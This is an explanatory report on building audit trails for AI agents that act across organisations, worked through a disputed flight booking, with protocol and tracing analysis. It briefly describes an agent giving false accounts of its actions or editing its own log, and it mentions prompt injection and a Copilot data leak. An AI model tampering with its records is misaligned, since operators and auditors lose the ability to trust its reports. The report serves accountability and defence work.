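# Audit trails for interactions between AI agents: the existing tools and their gaps

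## What must an audit trail of agent interactions show?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent, on behalf of a person or an organisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and controls its machines. The counterparty is the agent or service on the other side of an interaction, and it often has a different operator. Each operator usually has its own trust domain, which is a group of systems whose identities and rules are set by one authority. An administrator can look up any account and read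 any log within a trust domain, but by default nobody can do this across two domains, which causes most of the difficulty in auditing agents.

An audit trail is a set of linked records from which someone who was not present, and who need not trust the parties, can establish what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to document their own activities automatically, which is impossible with human employees. But such records are usually made for debugging, and a record that is good enough for debugging can be almost worthless for an audit. An engineer debugging her program has no reason to suspect that her colleagues doctored the log, and if a line is missing she can add a logging statement and run the program again. An auditor, such as a customer with a complaint or a court, can't rerun last month's purchase, and the organisation that supplies the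 records may lose money if they are accurate.

### A cheap flight that came back as business class

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which in turn contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, which raises the question of who is at fault.

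Several explanations fit that outcome. Her own agent may have passed on the destination but left out the word "cheap". The agency's agent may have received a price limit and ignored it. The airline's agent may have wrongly reported that economy was full. Or the user may have tapped "approve" on a screen that showed the fare class. Each explanation makes a different party responsible for the bill, and each operator has a reason to prefer one in which somebody else pays.

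No standard yet specifies what an audit trail of agent interactions must show. The Kühlewind and Birkholz document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper without official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In May 2026, Kühlewind submitted a request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), for an IETF session on the problem. She argued that system logs, tracing systems and authorisation frameworks each capture one aspect of behaviour, but lack a common way to connect a user's intent to the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the latest version of the Internet-Draft dates from September.

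NIST has so far limited its work to agents within an enterprise. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to tie an action back to a human's authorisation. Those are the right questions for the flight booking, but their first effort leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it mostly doesn't cover a booking that involves three companies. NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lists the work as still soliciting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

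### Six questions

Auditing is much older than AI agents, so existing rules are a natural starting point. For US government cloud services, FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the audit section of NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities associated with it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has the same list and suggests fields that typically supply this information: time stamps, source and destination addresses, user or process identifiers, a success or failure flag, and file names.

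Suppose the airline complies perfectly. Its record might read "ticket issued, 10:42, reservations server, request from the booking agency's address, success, agency account 7." The record includes every required item, but the user still can't tell from it whom to ask for her money.

Account 7 belongs to the agency, which might run hundreds of agents under it, or a human clerk might have typed the order. So the auditor needs to know *which agent acted*. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on agent identity, requires every agent to have a unique identifier, but the identifier is unique only within a trust domain. An auditor who reads "agent-42" in the airline's log therefore also needs to know which trust domain the agent belongs to, and whether the authority that issued the identifier can be trusted.

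An audit trail must also show on whose authority the agent acted, because identity doesn't establish permission. The general catalogue has a control for audit logging across organisations, but FedRAMP assigns it to none of its listed baselines, the sets of controls that cloud providers have to meet. According to the discussion of the control that Open Security Architecture reproduces, the first system usually captures who made the request, and later systems record only that it came from an authorised individual. For the flight, the airline could show that somebody authorised had asked for a ticket, but not that this user had, or that she had set a limit. Authority can also change halfway through. If the user approved a higher price at 10:41, the auditor needs the permission in force at 10:42, because her original instruction would be misleading.

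An audit trail must also show *what the agents said and did*. The word "cheap" was in a message, while the ticket is an entry in the airline's system. A transcript of the conversation can omit the purchase, and a list of purchases will normally omit the conversation. Kühlewind and Birkholz require both kinds of event to be recorded and linked, with separate record types for conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission.

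The auditor must also know *in what order events happened and through which steps*. If the airline's agent reported a full economy cabin before the purchase, that report may explain the purchase, but if the report came afterwards, it looks more like an excuse. The NIST catalogue includes a trail whose time stamps agree to within a chosen tolerance, but that trail covers one organisation's system, and here three companies each run their own clocks. Even perfect clocks would not show which request led to which ticket when an agency's agent handles forty bookings in the same second.

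An auditor who has all of that still needs to know *on what information the agent chose business class, and why*. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes between what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. The false report about economy seats influenced the booking but did not justify it. A log that only places the report just before the purchase would not show that difference. This is probably the hardest of the six questions, because part of the answer lies inside a language model.

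Finally, *are the records unaltered and complete?* Every other answer depends on this one. Research on agents has not given it much attention. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of traces protected against tampering. Completeness is harder to check than alteration, because comparing copies can reveal an edited record but not an entry that nobody wrote.

Parts of this list come from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for governing agents using information about where, why, how and by whom they are used. It assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It can also carry details such as the agent's developer and permitted scope. In the paper's example, a regulator who hears of a scam matches the identifier on the transactions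 to those details and asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. Real-time monitoring flags bad behaviour as it occurs but doesn't need a stored log, so on its own it leaves an auditor little to read. Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs for use after an incident.

Chan and colleagues also note that the deployer (roughly what this report calls the operator) can see everything that goes into and out of its agent, while a tool provider sees only the traffic that reaches its own service. In the flight example, the user's operator therefore has her request and the agency's reply, but nothing of what the agency said to the airline. Chan and colleagues suggested combining logs to follow groups of agents, but did not call for immediate adoption, since a detailed log of an agent's activity can amount to a log of its user's life. Even so, financial rules such as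 the EU's PSD2 already require transactions to be attributable and auditable, as Kühlewind and Birkholz note.

### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

Nearly every tool for answering the six questions relies on a few cryptographic building blocks.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single word, such as "economy" to "business", gives a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. So if the user's agent kept the hash of the agency's 10:40 offer and the agency later produces a different offer, comparing the hashes exposes the swap. This works only if the hash was stored where the agency couldn't change it, because anyone who can edit both the file and its stored hash can compute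 a new hash to match the edited file.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has a pair of related keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Software computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly this message. Security engineers call the goal non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny the message later. A valid signature does not prove that the message was true, when it was signed, or that the key had not been stolen.

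An access token is a small piece of data that a program presents to a service to show that it has permission for something. An authorisation server issues the token, often with a signature, and the service checks it before acting. The sample token in Kühlewind and Birkholz gives agent-42 permission to write to a calendar. It lists that permission, the server that issued the token, the agent it is for, the one service that should accept it, and an expiry time. Kühlewind and Birkholz add an audit portion with an identifier for the whole task and a list showing that authority passed from user-123 to agent-42. A token for the flight could in principle include a fare class and a maximum price in the same way.

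Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) do not prove who is presenting them. A log entry showing that somebody used agent-42's token is therefore evidence, but not proof, that agent-42 used it.

### Who might falsify or withhold a record?

Four parties have the opportunity, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

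An outsider has no legitimate part in the booking. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who steals an API key, or mimics a trusted peer, and then issues commands under a false identity. Every log might then show the user's agent ordering business class, even though every operator was honest. The operators and the auditor both want to stop an outsider, so ordinary security provides most of the protection, through credentials that a thief cannot reuse and log files that few people can open.

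A less familiar risk is that the agent itself makes the record wrong. A language model asked to describe what it did can give a fluent but false account without intending to deceive, and an agent with write access to its own log could change it. Strong credentials don't prevent either problem, because the agent is entitled to them. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted, and regard its records of itself as useful telemetry that cannot alone provide non-repudiation to a third party. The remedy is a boundary record, which the receiving service makes from the request it received, at the point where the action takes effect. For example, the airline's server records the fare class of the ticket it sold, regardless of what any agent wrote about the sale.

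Even if the agent doesn't control the log, its operator still does. The booking agency owns the machines, the files and the signing keys, so it can delete a damaging message, write a replacement and sign it with a genuine key. To rule this out, the agency has to commit to each record before it knows a dispute is coming, for instance by giving a hash of it to an independent party. This makes later changes detectable, but the agency can still record something false to begin with, so some designs add hardware evidence of which software was running.

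None of this covers the counterparty, because the user's operator can neither configure the agency's logging nor inspect its machines. The agency can claim that the price limit never arrived, or it can have no record to produce. *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, a copy of NIST's guidance, lists digital signatures and digital message receipts among the available techniques. With a receipt, the agency's agent would return a signed acknowledgement of the exact message, and the user's operator would keep it. This helps only if the counterparty agrees to issue receipts. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or operators who collude across all the roles.

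They also state that no single layer of existing technology is sufficient. The available tools line up with the six questions roughly like this:

| Question | Family of tools |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Workload identity: credentials, usually short-lived, for running programs |
| On whose authority? | Delegation tokens: access tokens that carry the chain of parties from the user to the agent |
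| What did the agents say and do? | Agent protocols and ordinary logs, including boundary records |
| In what order, and through which steps? | Distributed tracing: shared identifiers that travel with each request |
| On what information, and why? | Provenance records: the inputs, steps and parties behind an output |
| Are the records unaltered and complete? | Tamper-evident logs, receipts and independent witnesses, with remote attestation (hardware-backed evidence of which software ran) |

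## What do agent protocols and ordinary logs already record?

In a real version of the flight booking, the order for a business-class seat would probably use a standard format. Agents can send each other requests through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and they can call tools, such as a search engine or a reservations system, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Both protocols specify what a message must contain, but neither requires anyone to store it afterwards, so an auditor depends on whatever logs the companies kept.

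### The Agent2Agent protocol

Google released A2A in 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation. In A2A, the agent that makes a request is the client and the agent that answers is the server, so the booking agency's agent is a server to the user's agent and a client to the airline's. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for open agent standards, summarizes version 1.0 as four objects: an agent card, a task, a message and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced (here, the ticket).

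An agent card is a file in which an operator describes its agent. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1 format, the card includes the agent's name, skills, communication methods and security requirements. If the airline's card promised refundable fares, the user would want a copy saved that day, because the airline can change the file whenever it likes. An operator can sign its card to prove who published it.

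In Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, each message in a conversation has an identifier that its creator chooses, a role, and one or more parts that hold the content. The role shows only whether the client or the server sent the message, and a client's role is always "user", even if the client is another company's agent. The airline's records would therefore show an order from the booking agency's agent as a message from the "user", and a hurried reader might conclude that the customer herself had asked for business class. The format also has no standard field for when a message was sent, so the time has to come from the log of whoever stored the message.

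A task groups the messages about one piece of work. It has an identifier, a current status, artifacts and a history of earlier turns. A context identifier groups related tasks and messages, such as a search for flights and the later purchase. According to Google Cloud's *Task*, the server generates both identifiers. A message can include them and refer to earlier tasks, but all of these fields are optional.

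Each server creates its own identifiers, so the identifiers change when one agent delegates work to another. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting agents, gives the example of a client that sends work to a broker (an agent that passes work on), which then delegates to a second broker. The first broker gives the client a context ID and a task ID. The second broker issues a new pair, which the client never sees, and the first broker keeps the mapping between the two pairs.

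In the flight booking, the agency is the broker. The user's operator has one task ID and the airline has another, and only the agency, which may itself be at fault, can directly show that both IDs concern the same ticket. If the agency deleted its mapping between them, the other two companies could still try to match their records by passenger name, destination and time. That would usually work for an airline ticket, but identical price searches would be much harder to tell apart.

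### Nobody has to keep the conversation

An A2A client can request a task's history, but how much of it exists depends on the server. Version 1.0 added a request that lists the tasks a client is authorised to see in one context, up to 100 per page. Before that, the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a client that lost its task IDs could not retrieve the work. The user's operator could use the new request to recover its exchange with the agency, but not the agency's exchange with the airline.

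Implementations differ in what they return and store. Corti's *core concepts*, the documentation of a healthcare AI platform, explains that the reply to a sent message includes no history unless the client asks for it. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a Python library for A2A agents, defines an interface for storing tasks and their messages, which developers can implement with different kinds of storage. The interface also covers a separate store for context, in whatever form suits the agent. The agent may need only a condensed version of the conversation to continue, and that version could easily omit the word "cheap".

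According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, a server can answer a simple request with a single message, without creating a task or keeping any state. If the airline's agent answered the question about economy seats this way, the false reply that explains the booking might not be in any task history.

Agentic Portal's guide for companies, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, advises both client and server to log task IDs, session IDs, other correlation identifiers and trace context (the identifiers that link the receiver's records to the sender's). If both sides did this, an auditor could check one company's list of interactions against the other's. But the advice is not binding, and a company could follow it fully without storing the text of any messages.

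The A2A specification also adopts a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. A booking agency has good reason not to show its prompts and commercial rules to an airline, and an agent that can't access another company's memory can do less damage there. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the client gets a card, a task ID and the states that the task passes through.

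Because of this opacity, even a complete log of A2A messages shows an auditor only what passed between the two companies. If the agency's agent received a price limit and ignored it, the log would record the limit and the order that exceeded it, but not what happened in between.

### The Model Context Protocol

MCP connects a client, usually the application that runs the agent, to servers that offer tools. Suppose the airline offers a tool called "issue_ticket". The agency's agent would call it with a request that contains the tool's name and arguments such as the passenger, the destination and the fare class. In the samples in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the response has the same ID as the request, the result, and a flag for whether the tool failed. This is easier to audit than a chat between two agents, because the fare class is a separate argument and doesn't have to be inferred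 from a phrase like "something comfortable".

A request ID identifies a purchase only in combination with the client, the server and the time. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the ID to differ only from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so the sender can reuse it once the answer arrives. Different clients could also use the same ID, such as 2, because the samples in the specification use small whole numbers and any number of clients could follow them.

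One purchase can also have several request IDs. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client has to repeat the request under a new ID, according to the 2026 changelog of the Model Context Protocol. Two entries in the airline's log could therefore represent two tickets, or one ticket that the client requested again after the reply was lost.

A request for confirmation also produces a second ID. The server replies that it needs more input, and the client collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached. For the flight, the repeated call could contain the user's acceptance of the business-class fare, which an auditor would look for. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) now lets a server ask for input only while it is processing a client's request, so every such prompt belongs to a call that the user or her agent started.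 But the acceptance is the client's report of what the user clicked, and it does not prove that a person saw the screen.

Until July 2026, MCP also had sessions. The server could issue a session ID that the client had to send with every later request, so anyone with the server's log could find all the calls from one session. The release of 28 July removed sessions, and each request must now contain everything the server needs to process it. This lets operators spread requests over many machines. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an ID for it, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument.

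Investigators who relied on session IDs have lost a convenient label for linking calls, and if a server doesn't use identifiers such as basket numbers, its log may contain only unconnected requests. A basket number, where there is one, is probably better evidence than a session ID. Any log that keeps the calls' arguments will include it, and it links calls about the same purchase, whereas a single session could have included several unrelated purchases.

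Clients should also give their name and version with each request. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, senders report these details themselves and the protocol does not verify them. Servers can use them for display and debugging but should not rely on them for security decisions. An auditor should be just as careful with a log entry that names the "booking agency client, version 1.0".

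The July release also deprecated MCP's Logging feature, but this matters little to auditors because the feature sent diagnostic messages from a server to the client for debugging and did not keep permanent records. The Model Context Protocol project promises in its release announcement that the feature will keep working for at least twelve months. For new software, it recommends either the ordinary error output of a local program or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces, measurements and logs. The release also standardized the names of three optional fields for trace context, so that products from different vendors can find them.

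In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe argued that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is mostly right about logging but too harsh on tracing, since the specification now fixes the format of the trace fields. The closest thing to a logging requirement is a recommendation in MCP's guidance on tools that clients "should" log tool usage for audit purposes. The corresponding list for servers requires them to validate inputs and limit the rate of calls, but does not mention logging.

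### Five places to record one message

Suppose the agency's agent sends the airline an order for one business-class, non-cancellable seat. At least five systems could record it:

| Where | What it sees | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework's log | The instructions the agent received, its stated reason, and the order as it wrote it | The agency | Whether the order arrived unchanged and took effect; anything the software did not log |
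| Gateway between the agents | The order in transit, the credentials with it, and any rule that allowed or blocked it | Whoever runs the gateway, often the agency | The agent's reasons; traffic that takes another route; what the airline did next |
| Receiving service's log | The order as it arrived, the account behind it, and the ticket sold | The airline, sometimes with its cloud provider | The user's instruction and the agency's reasons; often the content of the order |
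| Operating system (auditd, eBPF) | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The agency, as administrator of the machine | The purpose of an action; normally the text inside encrypted connections; effects on the airline's machines |
| Model provider's log | The text that the agency sent to the model, and the answer or tool call that came back | The model provider | Whether the agency's software carried out the call; anything that bypassed the model |

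The agent framework is the software that prompts the model and carries out the tool calls it requests. Developers find its log useful because it can show the user's wish, the agent's explanation and the outgoing order together. But the log contains only what the developers chose to record. AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* lists failing to log tool calls as a common mistake, which leaves an operator unable to see which outside services its agent called or what data it exchanged with them.

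A gateway is a server that the agent's incoming and outgoing traffic passes through. MCP's July release made it easier for gateways to keep records. Requests sent over the web must now repeat the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can log a call to "issue_ticket" without reading the rest of the request. Servers reject requests whose headers and contents disagree. A server's developers can also mark individual arguments to be copied into the headers. If the airline marked the fare class, every gateway on the route could log it. MCP's guidance advises against marking passwords or personal data, because gateways can read the headers.

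Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, gives worked examples of gateway records. In one, an agent asks to delete the data of customer 12345. The gateway checks a rule for support staff and a rule for administrators, and refuses because neither permits the deletion. It records the tool's name, each rule, whether the rule matched, and the result. The proposal would also pass along identifiers for the agent and for the user who delegated authority to it. With these, the auditor could answer two more questions if the sender reported the identifiers truthfully.

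The same example accidentally shows how hard such records can be to read. The agent's entry for the deletion has the status "OK", while the gateway's entry has an error and a refusal. The entry for the default rule, which blocks whatever no other rule permits, has the action "allow", although the proposal's text prescribes "deny". These are presumably mistakes in an invented sample, but in a real dispute an investigator would have to find out which entry was wrong, and would not notice the discrepancy with only the agent's log.

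A gateway also isn't automatically neutral, because an agency that runs its own gateway can edit both logs.

The airline's reservations server can make a boundary record of the sale because the order takes effect there. That record is good evidence that the airline sold a business-class ticket in response to a particular request. The airline's other log entries can be weaker evidence. For example, if its agent told the agency that economy was full, the log of that reply shows that the agent made the claim, but not that the claim was true. Checking the claim requires the airline's seat inventory, which the airline also controls.

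Cloud providers offer some boundary records ready-made. AWS CloudTrail records calls to Amazon's cloud services, with the caller's identity, the time, the source address, the operation and usually its parameters. Amazon makes the record outside the customer's software, so an agent with ordinary permissions can't rewrite it. But CloudTrail would probably not record the order to the airline, because if both agents are just programs on rented machines, a message between them is not a call to an Amazon service. CloudTrail would record the agency's agent fetching a password from Amazon's password store, but it would record the agent reading a traveler's file from Amazon's file storage only if the agency had switched on that kind of logging.

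Even a log in the right place can lack the details needed to identify an attack. Bishop Fox, a security company, describes an attack in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant leaked data. The standard audit logs recorded the requests that carried the stolen data, but these looked the same as Copilot's routine calls. Bishop Fox warns of the same problem for any MCP server with a tool that fetches web pages. If the log contains only the tool's name and the word "invoked", then fetching a page of documentation and fetching secrets from an internal server produce identical entries. Security companies have an interest in alarming their customers, but this claim is easy to check.

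The operating system can record what a program does on its machine without relying on the program to log anything. On Linux, the auditd service logs system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. The administrator sets rules for which calls to log. A newer mechanism, eBPF, lets an administrator run small programs inside the operating system's core that collect data when chosen events occur. For the flight, either could show that a certain process connected to the airline at 10:42. The order itself would normally already be encrypted, and if one process serves forty customers, the entry doesn't show which customer the connection was for.

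An agency that rents its model from another company sends that company every prompt and gets back every answer, so the model provider's log may hold a second copy of much of the framework log, outside the agency's control. If the agency claims that it never received a price limit, but the limit is in the provider's copy of the prompt, that copy would contradict the claim. The provider can't tell whether the agency's software carried out a tool call that the model requested, or whether an airline's reply that appears in the prompt is genuine. If the agency runs a model on its own machines, no outside provider has a copy.

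### Stated purposes and observed effects

A framework log might record an agent's stated reason for a decision, such as "The user values comfort, so I chose business class." This would be useful to an auditor, but it is self-reported, since a model wrote it and the agency stored it. The operating system's log is much harder for the agent to fake, but an entry such as "connected to the airline, sent 2,140 bytes" is consistent with every explanation of what went wrong.

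Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to join the two levels with eBPF in *AgentSight*. Their tool attaches one set of probes to the agent's encryption software and copies the agent's exchanges with its model in unencrypted form. Another set of probes in the operating system's kernel records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. AgentSight then matches the two streams, for example by linking a command in the model's answer to a program that starts shortly afterwards. A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious patterns.

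Developers do not have to change an agent's code to use AgentSight, and the agent can't hide an action from it merely by failing to log it. The researchers report that the tool detected a prompt injection attack, in which the agent reads text containing hostile instructions, and also detected agents wasting resources in repetitive loops. It slowed the agents down by less than 3%, which is low enough for routine use if the figure holds for workloads beyond those tested.

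AgentSight is more useful to an operator that distrusts its agent than to a customer who distrusts the operator. It runs on the operator's machine with administrator rights, so the booking agency could switch it off or edit its output. AgentSight also has to infer the link between a stated purpose and an observed effect, and that inference is probably less reliable when many agents act at the same time on one machine.

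For the refund dispute, comparing the agency's framework log with the airline's boundary record would probably be more useful, because the two companies have different interests. If both show an order for business class, the airline supplied what the agency ordered, and the auditor can then examine why the agency ordered it. If the agency's log shows economy and the airline's record shows business, either one record is false or the order changed in transit. A gateway or a model provider might have a third copy that resolves the discrepancy.

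### Common log formats

Comparing logs is easier if both companies use the same format. Syslog, a format that dates from the 1980s, is still widely used. Its current standard, RFC 5424 from the IETF, gives each entry a severity, a time stamp, the names of the machine and the application, a process ID and a message type, followed by optional named values and free text. A developer can put an A2A task ID among the named values, but RFC 5424 does not define a name for it. The agency might write "task" where the airline writes "job", and someone would have to configure the software that compares the logs to match the two names.

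The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, standardises what log entries mean. It sorts events into classes, such as logins, calls to a service and program launches, and fixes the names of the fields in each class. An investigator can then search for everything one account did across products from different vendors. OCSF's first stable version, from 2023, has no class for a conversation between agents. Organisations can add their own extensions, and they could store A2A's context ID in OCSF's general field for an identifier that links related events.

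With one shared identifier, an auditor could collect every entry about the flight booking from all three companies. AWS recommends that the application create such an identifier and that agents include it in every message to each other, partly because the identifiers from tracing systems often change when a message waits in a queue. The identifier would not show the auditor which message answered which, or who had delegated what to whom. The companies would have to agree on fields for that, and the agency would have to copy the identifier from the user's request into its order to the airline.

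## Can distributed tracing link the steps of several agents?

Distributed tracing gives related records a shared identifier and shows which operation led to which. Engineers developed it to find slow programs behind large websites, where one click can set off requests to dozens of programs. Each program saves a timed record of one operation, called a span, along with the ID of the span that caused it. The spans that share one identifier form a trace.

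### The trace header

Agents from different companies can contribute to the same trace only if the identifiers travel with their requests. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, defined a header for this in its Trace Context standard. A header is a labelled line that a program sends ahead of the content of a web request. With the standard's own sample values, it looks like this:

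`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | 32 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f), the same for every request in the trace |
| Parent ID | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | 16 hexadecimal digits for the span that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | A set of on/off switches; here, "sampled" is on, so the sender may have recorded its span |

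A companion header, tracestate, holds up to 32 entries, in which tracing products can put their own data. W3C's separate Baggage specification defines a third header, which applications can use to pass along any names and values, such as "booking=7F3K". This header could carry the shared identifier that AWS recommends. But receivers don't have to log baggage, and every company further down the chain can read it, which is a privacy risk if the value identifies a customer. MCP's three optional trace fields hold the same kinds of data as these three headers.

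### The flight booking as a trace

In OpenTelemetry, the open standard that the MCP project recommends for new software, a span has a name, its own ID, the trace ID, its parent's ID, start and end times, and any number of attributes, which are named values such as the model used. It also has a kind, such as "client" for a request that a program sends, "server" for one it receives, or "internal" for work inside the program.

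If all three operators recorded spans, the trace of the booking might look like this. The short labels stand in for span IDs, and the airline's clock is a few seconds fast.

| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Operation | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | User's operator | Run the user's agent | 10:41:30–10:42:03 |
| A2 | A1 | User's operator | Call the agency's agent | 10:41:32–10:42:01 |
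| B1 | A2 | Agency | Handle the request | 10:41:33–10:42:00 |
| B2 | B1 | Agency | Ask the airline's agent about economy seats | 10:41:40–10:41:42 |
| C1 | B2 | Airline | Answer the question | 10:41:46–10:41:47 |
| B3 | B1 | Agency | Ask the model to choose a fare | 10:41:42–10:41:45 |
| B4 | B1 | Agency | Call the "issue_ticket" tool | 10:41:45–10:41:58 |
| C2 | B4 | Airline | Sell the ticket | 10:42:00–10:42:02 |

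When the user's agent calls the agency, its tracing software puts A2's ID in the header as the parent ID. The agency's software reads the header, creates B1 under the same trace ID and records A2 as its parent. When the agency orders the ticket, it sends the airline a new header with the same trace ID but B4 as the parent.

This improves on A2A's task IDs because the trace ID stays the same along the whole chain. The user's operator and the airline could therefore, without the agency's help, tell that A2 and C2 belong to one booking. But they could not tell how the two are connected, because the parent of C2 is B4, and only the agency has a record of B4.

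The header carries identifiers, but the spans stay in whatever system each operator uses to store them. An auditor who wants the whole table has to collect its rows from three companies, any of which could have edited its own. A parent link also shows only that the agency's call led to the sale, not whether the user had permitted it.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

Three companies' spans are easier to read together if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define operations such as "chat" for a model call, "create_agent", "invoke_agent", "invoke_workflow" and "execute_tool". In the booking, A2 and B2 would be "invoke_agent" spans, B3 would be a "chat" span and B4 would be an "execute_tool" span. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a call to a remote agent should have the kind "client", while a call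 to an agent inside the same program may be "internal". The span should also include the agent's ID, name and version where available, but the operator's software fills in these details, so they are no more reliable than the operator.

A conversation ID groups the messages of one conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* calls for tracing software to include the ID if it is readily available, for example because the agent framework manages the chat history. Developers who manage the history themselves can add the ID. The definition does not require two operators to use the same value, so the agency's conversation with the user's agent could have one ID in the agency's spans and another in the user's.

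The conventions leave out the text of messages unless somebody turns it on. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal data, and allows tracing software to shorten or filter them. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the same opt-in setting for the content of tool calls and their results. This default is sensible for privacy, but it would leave both the word "cheap" and the false answer about economy seats out of the booking trace. An auditor would see that the agency's request to the airline took two seconds and that the agency then bought a ticket.

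Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found the new repository for these conventions still labelled "Development" in August, without an official release. OpenTelemetry's own documentation gave the same status in a copy from April, and promised an update to the transition plan before the conventions were marked stable. Some secondary sources nevertheless describe them as finished. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrote that OpenTelemetry had stabilised them in June 2026. The June issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) announces stability for some Kubernetes attributes, but not for the AI conventions. It reports that the project moved these to their own repository so that the group behind them could work at its own pace. Shah probably mistook this move for stabilisation. Shah's summary also includes the attribute "gen_ai.system", which, according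 to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 had already replaced.

The replacement also affects auditors, because OpenTelemetry tells existing tracing software to keep producing the old names by default and to offer the new ones as an option. The agency and the user's operator could therefore both follow the guidance and still record their model providers under different names. A search for the new name would miss the records under the old one without any warning.

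#### Did OpenTelemetry adopt a span for messages between agents?

In an October 2025 post in *Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft's paulshealy (2025) presented additions that Microsoft and Cisco's incubation arm had developed for the conventions. One was a span called "agent_to_agent_interaction", which would trace communication between agents. The post also refers to changes that OpenTelemetry had merged, so a reader could easily assume that OpenTelemetry had merged all the additions.

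OpenTelemetry has adopted part of Microsoft's proposals, but apparently not the agent-to-agent span. The conventions now have attributes for a tool's arguments and results, and for evaluations of an agent's work. But the span is missing from the contents of the official page that OpenTelemetry published in April 2026, and from the operations in the registry, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. Wang's description of the new repository doesn't mention the span either, although it does include "plan", an operation that resembles another of Microsoft's proposals.

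An "invoke_agent" span records some of the same information, since it shows that one agent called another. But the registry's AI attributes don't include an A2A task ID, so each operator that wants to record one has to invent a name for it. Developers also represent handovers in different ways. In the sample trace in Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a research agent hands its work to a writing agent by calling a tool named "transfer_to_writer", and the writing agent's span is nested under the tool's span. An auditor who looked only for direct calls between agents could miss this handover.

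Products vary even more than the conventions do. In May 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) ranked 13 tools that produce OpenTelemetry data for AI and placed five in the top tier. Two at the bottom replaced the standard attributes with their own, and one in the middle used the right names but sent every number as text. The ranking is the informal judgment of one engineer at Datadog, and he did not measure how many records go missing. But he describes how mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard without any error message, which would worry an auditor.

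Translating attribute names can fix part of this problem. The May issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) describes a new component that converts two rival sets of names into the official ones without changes to the agents. The component can't restore attributes that were never recorded.

### Most systems keep only a sample

Tracing every request takes storage and computing time, so large systems usually keep a small share of their traces. Suppose each of the three operators keeps 1%. If they choose independently, the probability that all three keep their part of a booking's trace is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the user's operator decides first and the others follow the "sampled" flag in its header, the probability rises to one in a hundred, which still leaves 99 out of 100 disputed bookings without a trace.

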